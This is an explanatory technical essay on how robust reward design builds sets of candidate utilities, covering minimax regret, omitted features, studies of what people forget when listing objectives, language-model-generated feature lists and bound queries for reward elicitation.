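# Where the set of candidate true utilities comes from in robust reward design

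## Candidate sets, features and what a robust guarantee promises

Robust reward design is a family of methods for choosing an artificial agent's behaviour when nobody can write down exactly what the agent should achieve. The *designer* is the person or team that wants something from the agent. Their *true utility* is what they want, whether or not they can state it. They write down a *proxy reward*, or train one from data, and it may differ from the true utility. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her proxy doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the proxy drives straight through it.

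A robust method starts from a *candidate set*, a collection of utility functions any of which might be the true one, and looks for behaviour that does acceptably under all of them rather than maximising the proxy. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over the candidates. Either way, the designer no longer has to name the true utility function, as long as the set contains it. The remaining difficulty is deciding what goes into the set, which a person or some procedure still has to do.

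### Policies, occupancy and features

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward at each step. The probabilities of where each action leads are known. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so later rewards count for less.

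The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The value of a policy is then the sum, over states and actions, of its occupancy times the reward, $u(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that this linearity makes uncertainty about rewards much easier to handle than uncertainty about how the world responds to actions.

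A reward function over thousands of states is too large for anyone to specify entry by entry, so designers usually describe it through *features*, measurable properties on which a utility can depend. For a robot carrying coffee these might be the tilt of the cup, the distance to a laptop and the distance to a person. With a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ and a vector of weights $w$, the reward is $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the value of a policy becomes

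$$u_w(\pi)=w\cdot\Phi(\pi),\qquad \Phi(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

Even a complicated policy is now represented only by a short list of feature scores, and a candidate utility is a list of weights on those scores. This is convenient, but it creates a problem because two policies with the same scores have the same value under every candidate, however else they differ.

### Regret, worst cases and the guarantee

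Suppose the candidate set is $U$. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, set out the standard way to choose from it when nobody can put probabilities on the candidates. It has three steps:

$$R(\pi,u)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi')-u(\pi)$$

$$MR(\pi,U)=\max_{u\in U}R(\pi,u)$$

$$MMR(U)=\min_{\pi}MR(\pi,U)$$

The top line is regret, which is how much $\pi$ loses against the best policy for $u$ if $u$ is the true utility. *Max regret* is the largest such loss over all candidates, as though an adversary chose the utility after seeing the policy. *Minimax regret* is the rule that picks the policy with the smallest max regret, and also the name for that smallest value. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend these definitions to sequential problems, where minimax regret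 is considerably harder to compute. They credit the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies worst-case regret to training language models on human judgements, with a set of rewards built around an estimated one.

The older alternative is *maximin*, which ignores what other policies could have achieved and picks the policy whose worst value is highest:

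$$\max_{\pi}\min_{u\in U}u(\pi).$$

Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative. A candidate under which every policy does badly can determine the maximin choice, even though nothing the agent does would help much if that candidate were true. A policy has regret only under candidates for which another policy would have done better.

What minimax regret buys is a certificate. If $\pi$ has max regret $\delta$ and $u^*$ is the true utility, then

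$$u^*\in U\;\Longrightarrow\;\max_{\pi'}u^*(\pi')-u^*(\pi)\le\delta.$$

Because $\delta$ is the largest loss over all of $U$, it is at least as large as the loss at any one member. This argument requires no assumption about how likely each candidate is, but it does require the true utility to be in $U$. Otherwise, the inequality gives no bound. Also, $\delta$ measures loss relative to the best available policy, so a terrible policy can have zero regret if every available policy is terrible.

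Every guarantee in this field assumes that the true utility is among the candidates. A maximin policy guarantees a minimum value if the true utility is in the set. A Bayesian method weights its claims by the *posterior*, the distribution over utilities after seeing the evidence, so the true utility must be in the *posterior support*, the set of utilities with non-zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probability by likelihood, so a utility that starts at zero stays at zero however much evidence arrives.

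### Three plans

For example, an agent might have three plans, each scored on two features. Plan A scores (10, 0), plan B (0, 10) and plan C (6, 6). The designer knows that both features are good but not how they trade off, so the candidate set contains every pair of non-negative weights that sum to 1.

| Plan | Feature scores | Loss if all weight is on feature 1 | Loss if all weight is on feature 2 | Max regret |
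|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | (6, 6) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the two extremes need checking, because regret is a convex function of the weights and a convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint. Between the extremes, C does even better. With equal weights, it scores 6, while A and B each score 5. The minimax regret choice is therefore C, which guarantees that the designer loses at most 4. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would reduce their maximum regret from 10 to 5, which is still more than C's 4.

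Maximin also picks C here, since C never scores below 6 and the others can score 0, but this agreement depends on where each feature's zero point is set. Subtracting A's scores from every plan puts A at (0, 0), B at (−10, 10) and C at (−4, 6). The designer's preferences haven't changed, because under any given weights all three plans have moved by the same amount. But the worst values are now 0, −10 and −4, so maximin switches to A. Max regret stays at 10, 10 and 4, since regret subtracts one plan's value from another's and the shift cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when planning with maximin over a posterior. They point out that a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, so a maximin planner needs a reference against which to measure reward, such as the robot's starting state or the feature scores it would have collected in training.

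What about simply averaging? With a posterior over weights, the obvious move is to maximise expected utility. But because utility is linear in the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\cdot\Phi(\pi)\right]=\mathbb{E}[w]\cdot\Phi(\pi),$$

and the agent behaves exactly as if the mean weights were certain. Imagine one posterior that is sure the weights are (0.7, 0.3), and another that gives a 70% chance to (1, 0) and a 30% chance to (0, 1). Averaging gives A a value of 7, C a value of 6 and B a value of 3 in both cases, so the agent picks A. In the second case A has a 30% chance of being worth nothing, and that makes no difference to the choice. A risk-neutral designer who can learn nothing further might accept this. It does mean that the work of constructing a whole distribution contributes only its mean, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case among samples from the posterior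 instead.

Now suppose that plan C does one unit of damage, worth −20 to the designer, while A and B do none. Damage is not among the features, so C still scores (6, 6), minimax regret still picks it, and the certified bound on regret is still 4. If all the weight on the represented features belongs to feature 1, A is truly worth 10 and C is worth 6 − 20 = −14, so the designer loses 24 by choosing C. The smallest possible loss is 19, which occurs when the weights are equal. C is the worst of the three plans under every weighting the rule considered, even though the calculation was correct.

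No candidate ranks C last, because C is worth 6 under all of them and the worse of A and B is never worth more than 5. Wider bounds on the weights would help here, but only because there are so few plans: weights of −9 and −10 reproduce the true differences between the three plans exactly. If we add a plan D that scores (6, 6) and does no damage, C and D tie under every utility that depends only on the two features, linear or otherwise, while the true utility separates them by 20.

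Now suppose the agent does represent damage, and the candidate set allows any weight on it from −20 to 0, even though the designer never mentioned it. With the original three plans, C's max regret rises to 24, while A and B stay at 10. Minimax regret drops C, and the best choice is the coin toss between A and B, with a max regret of 5. The certified bound has risen from 4 to 5, but it is now true. In general, adding candidates can never lower max regret, because it is a maximum over the set. A small $\delta$ may mean that the designer knows a great deal, or that the set leaves out the utilities that would have raised it, and we can't tell which from $\delta$ alone.

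Omitting a feature does not always do harm. If all three plans had done the same amount of damage, the damage would have cancelled from every comparison and the loss would have stayed within 4. The loss a missing feature can cause depends on how much the available policies differ on that feature and how much the designer cares about it.

### Uncertain weights, overlooked features and omitted features

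The example contains three situations that papers on reward uncertainty often run together.

A feature has an *uncertain weight* when the designer has it in mind and the agent represents it, and the only doubt is how much it matters relative to other features, as with the two original features. Robust methods were built for this problem and handle it well.

An *overlooked feature* is one that the designer did not think of but that the agent's representation contains, so some candidates can depend on it. Damage was an overlooked feature in the version where C lost its place. Lava is another if the robot has a lava detector. Robustness helps only if the method leaves the overlooked feature's weight open. If the method sets that weight to zero because the designer didn't mention the feature, no candidate depends on it, and the robot's ability to detect it makes no difference.

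An *omitted feature* is one that affects the true utility but that no candidate utility can depend on. When a feature is omitted, the robust method still produces a certificate, but the certificate guarantees nothing about the true utility.

Methods for building candidate sets differ most in which of these they handle, and a claim to handle "reward uncertainty" does not specify which. Two recent robotics papers show how much can go wrong even when no feature is omitted. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee, concentrating on keeping the cup upright but passing the laptop at many different distances. In its model, each feature has its own attention parameter. When that parameter is near zero, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever the feature's true weight, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't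 care about the feature or just wasn't attending to it. The robot flags features whose values vary widely across demonstrations and asks the person for new demonstrations aimed at those features. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories, starting from a prior that is flat on the flagged features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when queries were few.

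Both papers assume that distance to the laptop is already on the list of features. The follow-up also shows how a feature can be on the list and still have almost no influence. It uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task and concentrates their weights near zero. When a query then tells the person which features to attend to, the method treats the answer as uninformative about the others. If the language model wrongly dismissed a relevant feature, its weight would therefore start near zero and stay there under such queries.

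Spreading probability over more weightings of the same features does not make up for an omitted feature either. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes that when several reward functions disagree, a good posterior should give the true reward high probability and have support on every intermediate trade-off between the features. For a traveller choosing flights, that means considering every rate of exchange between cost and time. This is sensible advice about weights, but no weighting of cost and time will account for the risk of a missed connection.

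Features can also omit something the true reward depends on when the learner observes every state variable. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests a case in which the true reward depends on products of different state variables, but the learner's features include only the square of each variable. In a small discrete world, one can avoid this problem by giving each state its own feature, which makes any reward over those states expressible. In continuous environments, according to the paper, the chosen basis limits how good the recovered reward can be. Even a separate feature for every state cannot capture the difference between a broken vase and an intact one if the state description treats them as the same.

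Several authors acknowledge this limit in their own methods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that their approach should not perform well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They suggest that encoding terrain as red, green and blue values would probably break it, since no linear function of the three colours is likely to represent the true reward well. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) similarly argues that inferring weights makes sense if a robot arm already has every relevant feature, but that there is little reason to expect an arm new to a factory floor to have one for the orientation of a chair.

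Detecting that a feature is missing is a different inference from estimating a weight. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) observes that even methods that keep a full distribution over objectives treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) adds this check as a separate step. Its method estimates how well the existing features explain what a person does and learns a new feature when the estimate is too low.

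## What people and language models leave out when they list what matters

Most candidate sets start from a list of features someone wrote, so a robust guarantee depends on how complete that list is. Decision researchers have measured this in people and found that their lists leave out things that matter.

### How much people forget

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three experiments with business students on decisions that mattered to them. Each student first wrote down the objectives they thought were relevant to the decision. The researchers then produced a master list of about 30 possible objectives. The student ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these matched something they had already written. A ticked item without a match was an objective the student considered relevant but had not listed.

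The first two experiments concerned the choice of a business school, which the students had already made. The third involved students who were still choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, received a reminder partway through, and could consult other people. Keeney also had records from a real case, in which he had interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software and merged their answers into a list that the group accepted as its own. The disk-drive maker Seagate had assembled that business from about a dozen acquisitions.

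| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Missing from the person's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme | 62 students | 13.6 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Choosing an executive MBA programme | 70 students | 14.3 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Choosing an internship, after a week's thought | 28 students | 14.8 | 7.9 (53%) |
| Aims of Seagate Software | 12 executives | 39 (shared list) | 24.8 (64%) |

Students often failed to list objectives that they later judged important. When students in the first experiment ranked their ten most important objectives, an average of four were missing from their own lists, and 71% of students had missed at least one of their top five. Students who had just seen their omissions might have ranked them too high or too low, so in the second experiment they gave their rankings a week later. The share who had missed one of their top five was higher, at 79%, and 35% had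 missed their most important objective. In the third experiment, students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had missed. A decoy that no student had mentioned averaged 2.9, which suggests that they weren't rating everything highly.

A tick on a master list may not show that somebody cared about an objective all along, because a long list can give people new ideas as well as remind them of old ones. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous, so they had little reason to look thorough, and that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that students were showing off, but a weaker one to the concern that the list gave them ideas. Students were also generous in matching their own words to the master list, which biased the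 result in the opposite direction by lowering the share of missing objectives. One student, for example, counted having a multicultural group of coworkers as a match for meeting senior managers.

The master list had gaps too. The researchers compiled the first version through brainstorming and conversations with former MBA students, and its 28 items did not include the school's ranking. So many participants wrote it in that the researchers added it for the second experiment. On average, students in the first experiment listed 1.8 objectives that had no counterpart on the master list. The experiments can therefore detect an omission only when the missing objective is on the master list. Objectives that both the participant and the researchers miss go unrecorded, and these are the most dangerous kind for a candidate set built from such a list.

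In the Seagate case, Keeney's interviews included prompts about customers, shareholders and society, but only one of the 12 executives named any objective concerning society. This omission is especially relevant to reward design, where a standard worry is harm to someone outside the task.

None of this proves that incomplete lists lead to bad decisions, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of it. A forgotten objective does harm only if the options differ on it, and the experiments didn't measure whether they did.

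### Which prompts help

People tend to forget related objectives together. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), a follow-up, sorted each master list from the earlier experiments into four categories of related objectives. In the category that each student had covered best, students in the first experiment had listed 2.60 objectives on average, compared with the 1.84 expected if they forgot at random. In the category they had covered worst, they had listed 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36. This pattern makes it less likely that the features on a list can stand in for the missing ones. If a designer forgets noise but remembers vibration, a weight on vibration may partly stand in for noise, but if they forget everything to do with the neighbours, no feature on the list can fill the gap.

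The follow-up tested several remedies. Showing people examples made the problem worse. Among 158 students, those who saw four sample objectives before writing their own lists later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those who saw none. Bond and colleagues suspect that the samples anchored the students' thinking. Students given category headings at the start wrote longer lists but still missed 7.9 objectives. Headings seem more useful on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed an average of 7.25 objectives, then added 4.5 more when shown headings.

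In the largest experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, then tried again with one of six prompts. Their first lists averaged 6.39 objectives.

| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning that people usually list fewer than half | 2.77 |
| The same warning, add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning, add at least six | 3.90 |
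| The same warning, add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same warning, with category headings | 3.56 |

Four out of five students who were only asked to review their lists added nothing. The warning led to most of the increase in additions, and a demanding target increased them further. Students rated the objectives they added about as important as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so they weren't padding their lists to reach the target. Bond and colleagues recommend that people try to double the length of their first list, and that members of a group each do this alone before comparing notes.

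An engineer could adopt this procedure in an afternoon, and probably should, but it still misses objectives. Even after the successful prompts, students who then saw the master list found many more that they considered relevant.

### What reward designers get wrong

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that train driving agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. It names eight attributes that a driving utility should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance driven for each time the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This measure covers only two of the eight attributes. A reward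 that counts progress but leaves out the passengers' experience can produce a car that accelerates and brakes harshly, because nothing in the reward penalizes harsh driving.

Nine of the rewards in the review contained enough detail for Knox and colleagues to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. The other two did little better when the comparison was between staying parked and a trip that might succeed or end in a crash. By a rough estimate, all nine would score driving above staying parked even if the car crashed as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.) This test can't distinguish a missing collision term from one that is too small, so the seven failures can't be counted as seven omitted features.

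Published rewards also contain things that don't belong in them. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included advice on how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Following this advice usually goes along with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. If a robust method takes its features from such a list and assumes each has a positive weight, every candidate utility will reward following the bad advice.

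All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people do this. All had some training in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

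Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Most rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 also worked when they were in opposite corners. The usual mistake was to rank the four conditions by how good they seemed, without adding up the reward over time. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for each step spent thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

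A robust method can deal with this error. Hunger and thirst were the right features, so a candidate set that let the four numbers vary would have contained a correct reward. The study can't show how often designers omit a feature, because Booth and colleagues supplied the features. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still finds that driving researchers pay too little attention to the design phase, and points out that good driving depends on region, weather and type of road. The best available figures for how much people forget are still those from the business students. Reward designers may do better because they watch their agents and revise, but watching reveals only the omissions that show up in the situations they test.

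### Feature lists written by a language model

Most of the students recognised what they had forgotten as soon as they saw it, so a machine that could produce a master list for any task would be useful. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have a language model write the features, then learn the weights from comparisons between invented outcomes. Their method, EARS, builds the reward without running the agent.

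1. One instance of a language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and some code describing what the agent can observe, and draw up objectives that people might have.
2. They drop every objective that the observations can't measure and turn each of the others into a short Python function. Nobody fixes the number of features in advance.
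3. The stakeholder model guesses how high and low each feature can go in one time step. Another call to the model converts this into a range for a whole episode, usually by multiplying by the number of steps.
4. The program draws a total for each feature at random from its range. This list of totals is an imagined trajectory, and it may be physically impossible.
5. A labeller chooses between two imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features. The program adds the answer to its data, picks another pair and repeats.

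For lockdown rules in a pandemic, a labeller might compare a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases to looser rules with more cases. The guessed ranges affect only which comparisons the labeller sees, and do not limit the resulting reward.

In the version that assumes error-free answers, the weights that remain possible form a candidate set. If $\Phi_k^{+}$ holds the feature totals of the trajectory that the labeller preferred in comparison $k$, and $\Phi_k^{-}$ those of the other, the set is

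$$W=\left\{w:\;-1\le w_i\le 1,\quad w\cdot(\Phi_k^{+}-\Phi_k^{-})\ge\epsilon\ \text{ for every } k\right\},$$

with $\epsilon=0.0001$, and ties become equalities. To choose the next question, the program looks for a pair of trajectories that some weights in $W$ rank one way and others rank the other way, and favours the pair with the largest gap between the two extremes. The limits of −1 and 1 sound restrictive but exclude very little. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves all preferences unchanged, so almost any set of trade-offs can shrink to fit. The limits contain no knowledge about what the designer wants.

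EARS ends by picking a single weight vector from $W$, although a robust planner could keep the whole set and minimise the maximum regret over it. A second version allows for noisy answers. It assumes that the labeller is more likely to choose the better trajectory when the difference in reward is larger. This version chooses questions by how much ten neural networks disagree, and its final linear fit puts no bounds on the weights.

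Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulators for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. The labels came either from the true reward or from Google's Gemini 3, which worked from a written description of the goals, and none came from people. They scored the learned reward by the rank correlation between its ordering of 500 simulated trajectories and the true reward's ordering, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

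Given the kind of description a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 on one of the insulin rewards, while a language model that wrote the reward directly scored 0.27. On the other insulin reward, the scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.79. On the first traffic reward, which combines speed, following distance and smooth driving, EARS scored about zero and direct writing scored 0.27. A much more detailed description raised EARS only to 0.20 on that reward, and EARS scored 0.32 on the harder of the two pandemic rewards.

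These scores don't show whether the feature lists were complete, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't measure completeness separately. A missing feature can lower the correlation, but so can bad labels or badly fitted weights. A high score doesn't prove a list was complete either, because two features that rise and fall together in the test trajectories can substitute for each other there and then diverge when an agent starts maximising one of them. Partly because training agents on these simulators takes a lot of resources, the researchers compared rankings instead of training an agent on the learned rewards.

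The tests that use the true reward as labeller have a further weakness. The true reward can't be applied to an imagined trajectory, which consists only of the generated features, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit a function of those features to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories and use it to answer the questions. The function can't represent a preference about a feature that the language model left out, and it is fitted to the same trajectories that are later used for scoring.

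Step 2 removes any objective that the agent's observations can't measure, even if the stakeholder model thought of it. Other omissions are easy to miss because the remaining list looks sensible. For the pandemic task, the paper illustrates the idea with three possible features, which the method did not generate: the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the current rules, and hospital capacity. Both of the true pandemic rewards also penalise changing the rules, and one of them penalises tightening the rules when infections are low. An agent rewarded only on the three features would have no direct reason to avoid changing the rules every day.

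The procedure from the business-school experiments would be a good way to test whether language models supply the features that people forget. People would write their own lists first, then tick items on a generated list, and any ticked items missing from their own lists would be the model's additions. Writing first matters because the sample objectives worked so badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave tests with human stakeholders to future work, including whether people can understand imagined trajectories that could never happen.

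### What a longer list costs

Listing everything the agent can observe, and relying on the robust method to handle the list, would turn many omitted features into overlooked ones. That would be an improvement, but it would also complicate the regret calculation and increase the number of questions.

Suppose that each weight $w_i$ can lie anywhere between $l_i$ and $h_i$, whatever the others are. The most that policy $\pi$ can lose against some other policy $\pi'$ is

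$$\max_{w}\,w\cdot\left(\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)\right)=\sum_i\max\left(l_i d_i,\;h_i d_i\right),\qquad d_i=\Phi_i(\pi')-\Phi_i(\pi).$$

The possible loss is the sum of the features' contributions. A feature on which the two policies agree contributes nothing, so listing it doesn't change the total. If the policies differ on a feature and the designer can't say whether more of it is good or bad, listing it always increases the possible loss.

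Suppose a robot's job is worth 10 more to the designer than standing idle, before counting side effects. Doing the job also changes $n$ other features by one unit each, and the designer knows only that each change is worth between −1 and 0. If the robot does the job with probability $p$, its regret is $10(1-p)$ when the changes are harmless and $p(n-10)$ when they are all as bad as possible. For $n$ of 10 or more, the robot minimizes its maximum regret by making these two losses equal, which gives $p=10/n$.

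| Extra features that the job changes | Chance that the robot does the job | Max regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 5 |
| 40 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 9 |

A designer who doesn't mind any of the changes suffers this whole loss, on average, because the robot mostly stands still. Maximin is stricter. If idleness has zero utility, a maximin robot never does the job once there are more than 10 such features. Duplicate features make this worse. Knox and colleagues mention a driving utility that penalises both collisions and repair costs, each of which includes damage to the car. If the two weights vary independently, the worst case penalises the same damage twice.

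The other option is to ask the designer questions. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so fixing $n$ weights relative to one another, each to one part in 16, takes at least $4(n-1)$ answers. Four features need 12 answers, and the pandemic simulator's 312 state variables would need 1,244, even if the designer never made a mistake.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the generated features with the simulator's raw observations, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. They attribute the drop to how the program chooses its questions. The candidate utilities differ most on variables that nobody has asked about yet, so the program asks about these, including many that have nothing to do with any objective. Declaring most of the variables irrelevant at the outset would save questions, but the result would then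 depend on whoever made that judgement, much as it did with the shorter list. Even the longest list includes only what the agent's sensors record.

The figure of 1,244 is for the case where every weight needs the same precision, which is rare. A weight matters only if some plausible value of it would change which policy is best, so the designer can skip most of the possible questions if the method picks the right ones. Bound queries, in which the designer says whether a particular reward value is above or below some number, are based on this idea.

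## Bounds built from a designer's answers

Regan and Boutilier's method starts with a lowest and a highest plausible reward for each state-action pair. These intervals form a box with one dimension per pair, and every reward function inside the box is a candidate. The designer then answers bound queries of the form "is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the pair's interval, so either answer halves the interval.

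Few people can say whether an outcome is worth 0.5, so Regan and Boutilier suggest asking the question as a *standard gamble*, a device from decision analysis. If the worst reward is 0 and the best is 1, the designer can answer whether $r(s,a)$ is at least 0.5 by saying whether they would rather have that outcome for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst. Regan and Boutilier leave open the problem that people may call a state good because it leads to other good states. The planner already adds up later rewards, so a designer who includes them in the answer counts them twice.

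### Finding the policy with the smallest regret

Other kinds of answer tie several rewards together, as when the designer prefers one outcome to another. Each answer is then a linear inequality, and the candidate set is a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, which we can write as $U=\{r: Cr\le d\}$. A box is the simplest case. If $M$ is the set of occupancy measures that policies can produce, the minimax regret problem is

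$$\min_{\mu\in M}\;\max_{\mu'\in M}\;\max_{r\in U}\;\; r\cdot\mu'-r\cdot\mu.$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's policy, and the adversary picks the reward $r$ and the best policy $\mu'$ for it. Planners usually work backwards one time step at a time, but here that would let the adversary pick a different reward at every step, when the designer has only one reward function. Regan and Boutilier instead look for the smallest $\delta$ such that $r\cdot\mu'-r\cdot\mu\le\delta$ for every $\mu'$ and every $r$. That is an infinite number of constraints, but only a few of them affect the answer, and a loop finds those few:

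1. Start with a short list of pairs $(\mu',r)$.
2. Find the policy with the smallest $\delta$ against the pairs on the list. This is the *master problem*, an ordinary linear program.
3. Search all of $M$ and $U$ for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. This is the adversary's *subproblem*.
4. If that regret equals $\delta$, stop. Otherwise, add the pair to the list and return to step 2.

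The master problem's $\delta$ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret because the problem includes only some of the adversary's options. The subproblem's result is an upper bound because it is the max regret of an actual policy. The designer can therefore stop early and still have valid bounds on the true value.

The three plans from the first section have feature scores of (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (6, 6) for C. If the list starts with the pair of plan A and all the weight on feature 1, the master problem selects A, which has no regret against that pair. The subproblem then finds plan B with all the weight on feature 2, which gives A a regret of 10. With both pairs on the list, the master problem selects C with a $\delta$ of 4. The subproblem finds no pair that gives C a regret above 4, so the loop ends with only two of the infinitely many weightings on its list.

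Step 3 takes the most computation, because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) points out that the whole problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Regan and Boutilier also tried a shortcut that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the shortcut can miss the adversary's best choice, so it gives only a lower bound on regret, and a small value does not guarantee that the true regret is small.

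### Choosing what to ask

Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing the next question. *Halve largest gap* asks about the widest interval. *Current solution* uses the two policies from the loop, the agent's $\mu$ and the adversary's $\mu'$. If $\Delta(s,a)$ is the width of an interval, it asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$\max\{\mu(s,a),\;\mu'(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a).$$

A pair that neither policy visits scores zero however wide its interval is, because its reward contributes nothing to the value of either.

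The first test used 20 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. Simulated designers answered every question correctly from the true reward, which lay inside the starting box by construction. The current-solution rule brought minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. Cutting all 50 intervals to a sixteenth of their width would have taken 200 questions. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to prove this.

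At the end, 67.8% of the total interval length remained under the current-solution rule, compared with 15.6% under the largest-gap rule. The largest-gap rule removed far more uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. Under the current-solution rule, most rewards received no questions, while a few received up to eight each.

This is efficient because many reward functions share the same best policy. In the three-plan example, let $t$ be the weight on feature 1. Plan B is best when $t$ is at most 0.4, C is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and A is best from 0.6 upwards. Suppose the designer says that $t$ is at least 0.5, and then that it is at least 0.75. A is now the best plan under every remaining candidate, so its max regret is zero, even though a quarter of the original interval is left. Finding out whether $t$ is 0.8 or 0.9 would not change which plan is best. Oh and Kim describe the general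 case, in which the reward polytope divides into convex regions, one for each policy that is best under some candidate. Regret reaches zero once the candidate set fits inside one region, which may be large.

The second test was closer to a real application. A data centre has three units of computing resource to divide between two servers, each of which faces one of three levels of demand. This gives 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Minimax regret and the true loss both fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of 106.5 pairs, about 12% of the total. When the program used maximin to choose policies and questions instead, its questions covered just over 68%. Regan and Boutilier used the fractional shortcut for this problem, so the near-zero minimax regret is a lower bound. The fall in true loss is better evidence, though we can measure it only in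 simulation.

### What a certificate of zero regret depends on

For the other 88% of the pairs, the program had only the starting bounds. If one of those bounds is wrong, the program may never ask the question that would correct it. Efficient questioning therefore makes the result depend more on the designer's initial assumptions.

Even direct questions may not correct bounds that exclude the true reward. Suppose a designer, thinking of mud and grass, limits every terrain reward to between −1 and 1, but one square contains lava, whose true reward is −100. The designer recognises the lava and answers "no" each time the program asks whether that square's reward is at least $b$. After five questions the interval runs from −1 to −0.9375. It will keep shrinking towards −1 but never extend below it, because the program picks each $b$ inside the current interval. A long run of identical answers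 is a warning that the true reward may lie outside the bounds. Asking whether the reward is at least −1 would have exposed the error immediately.

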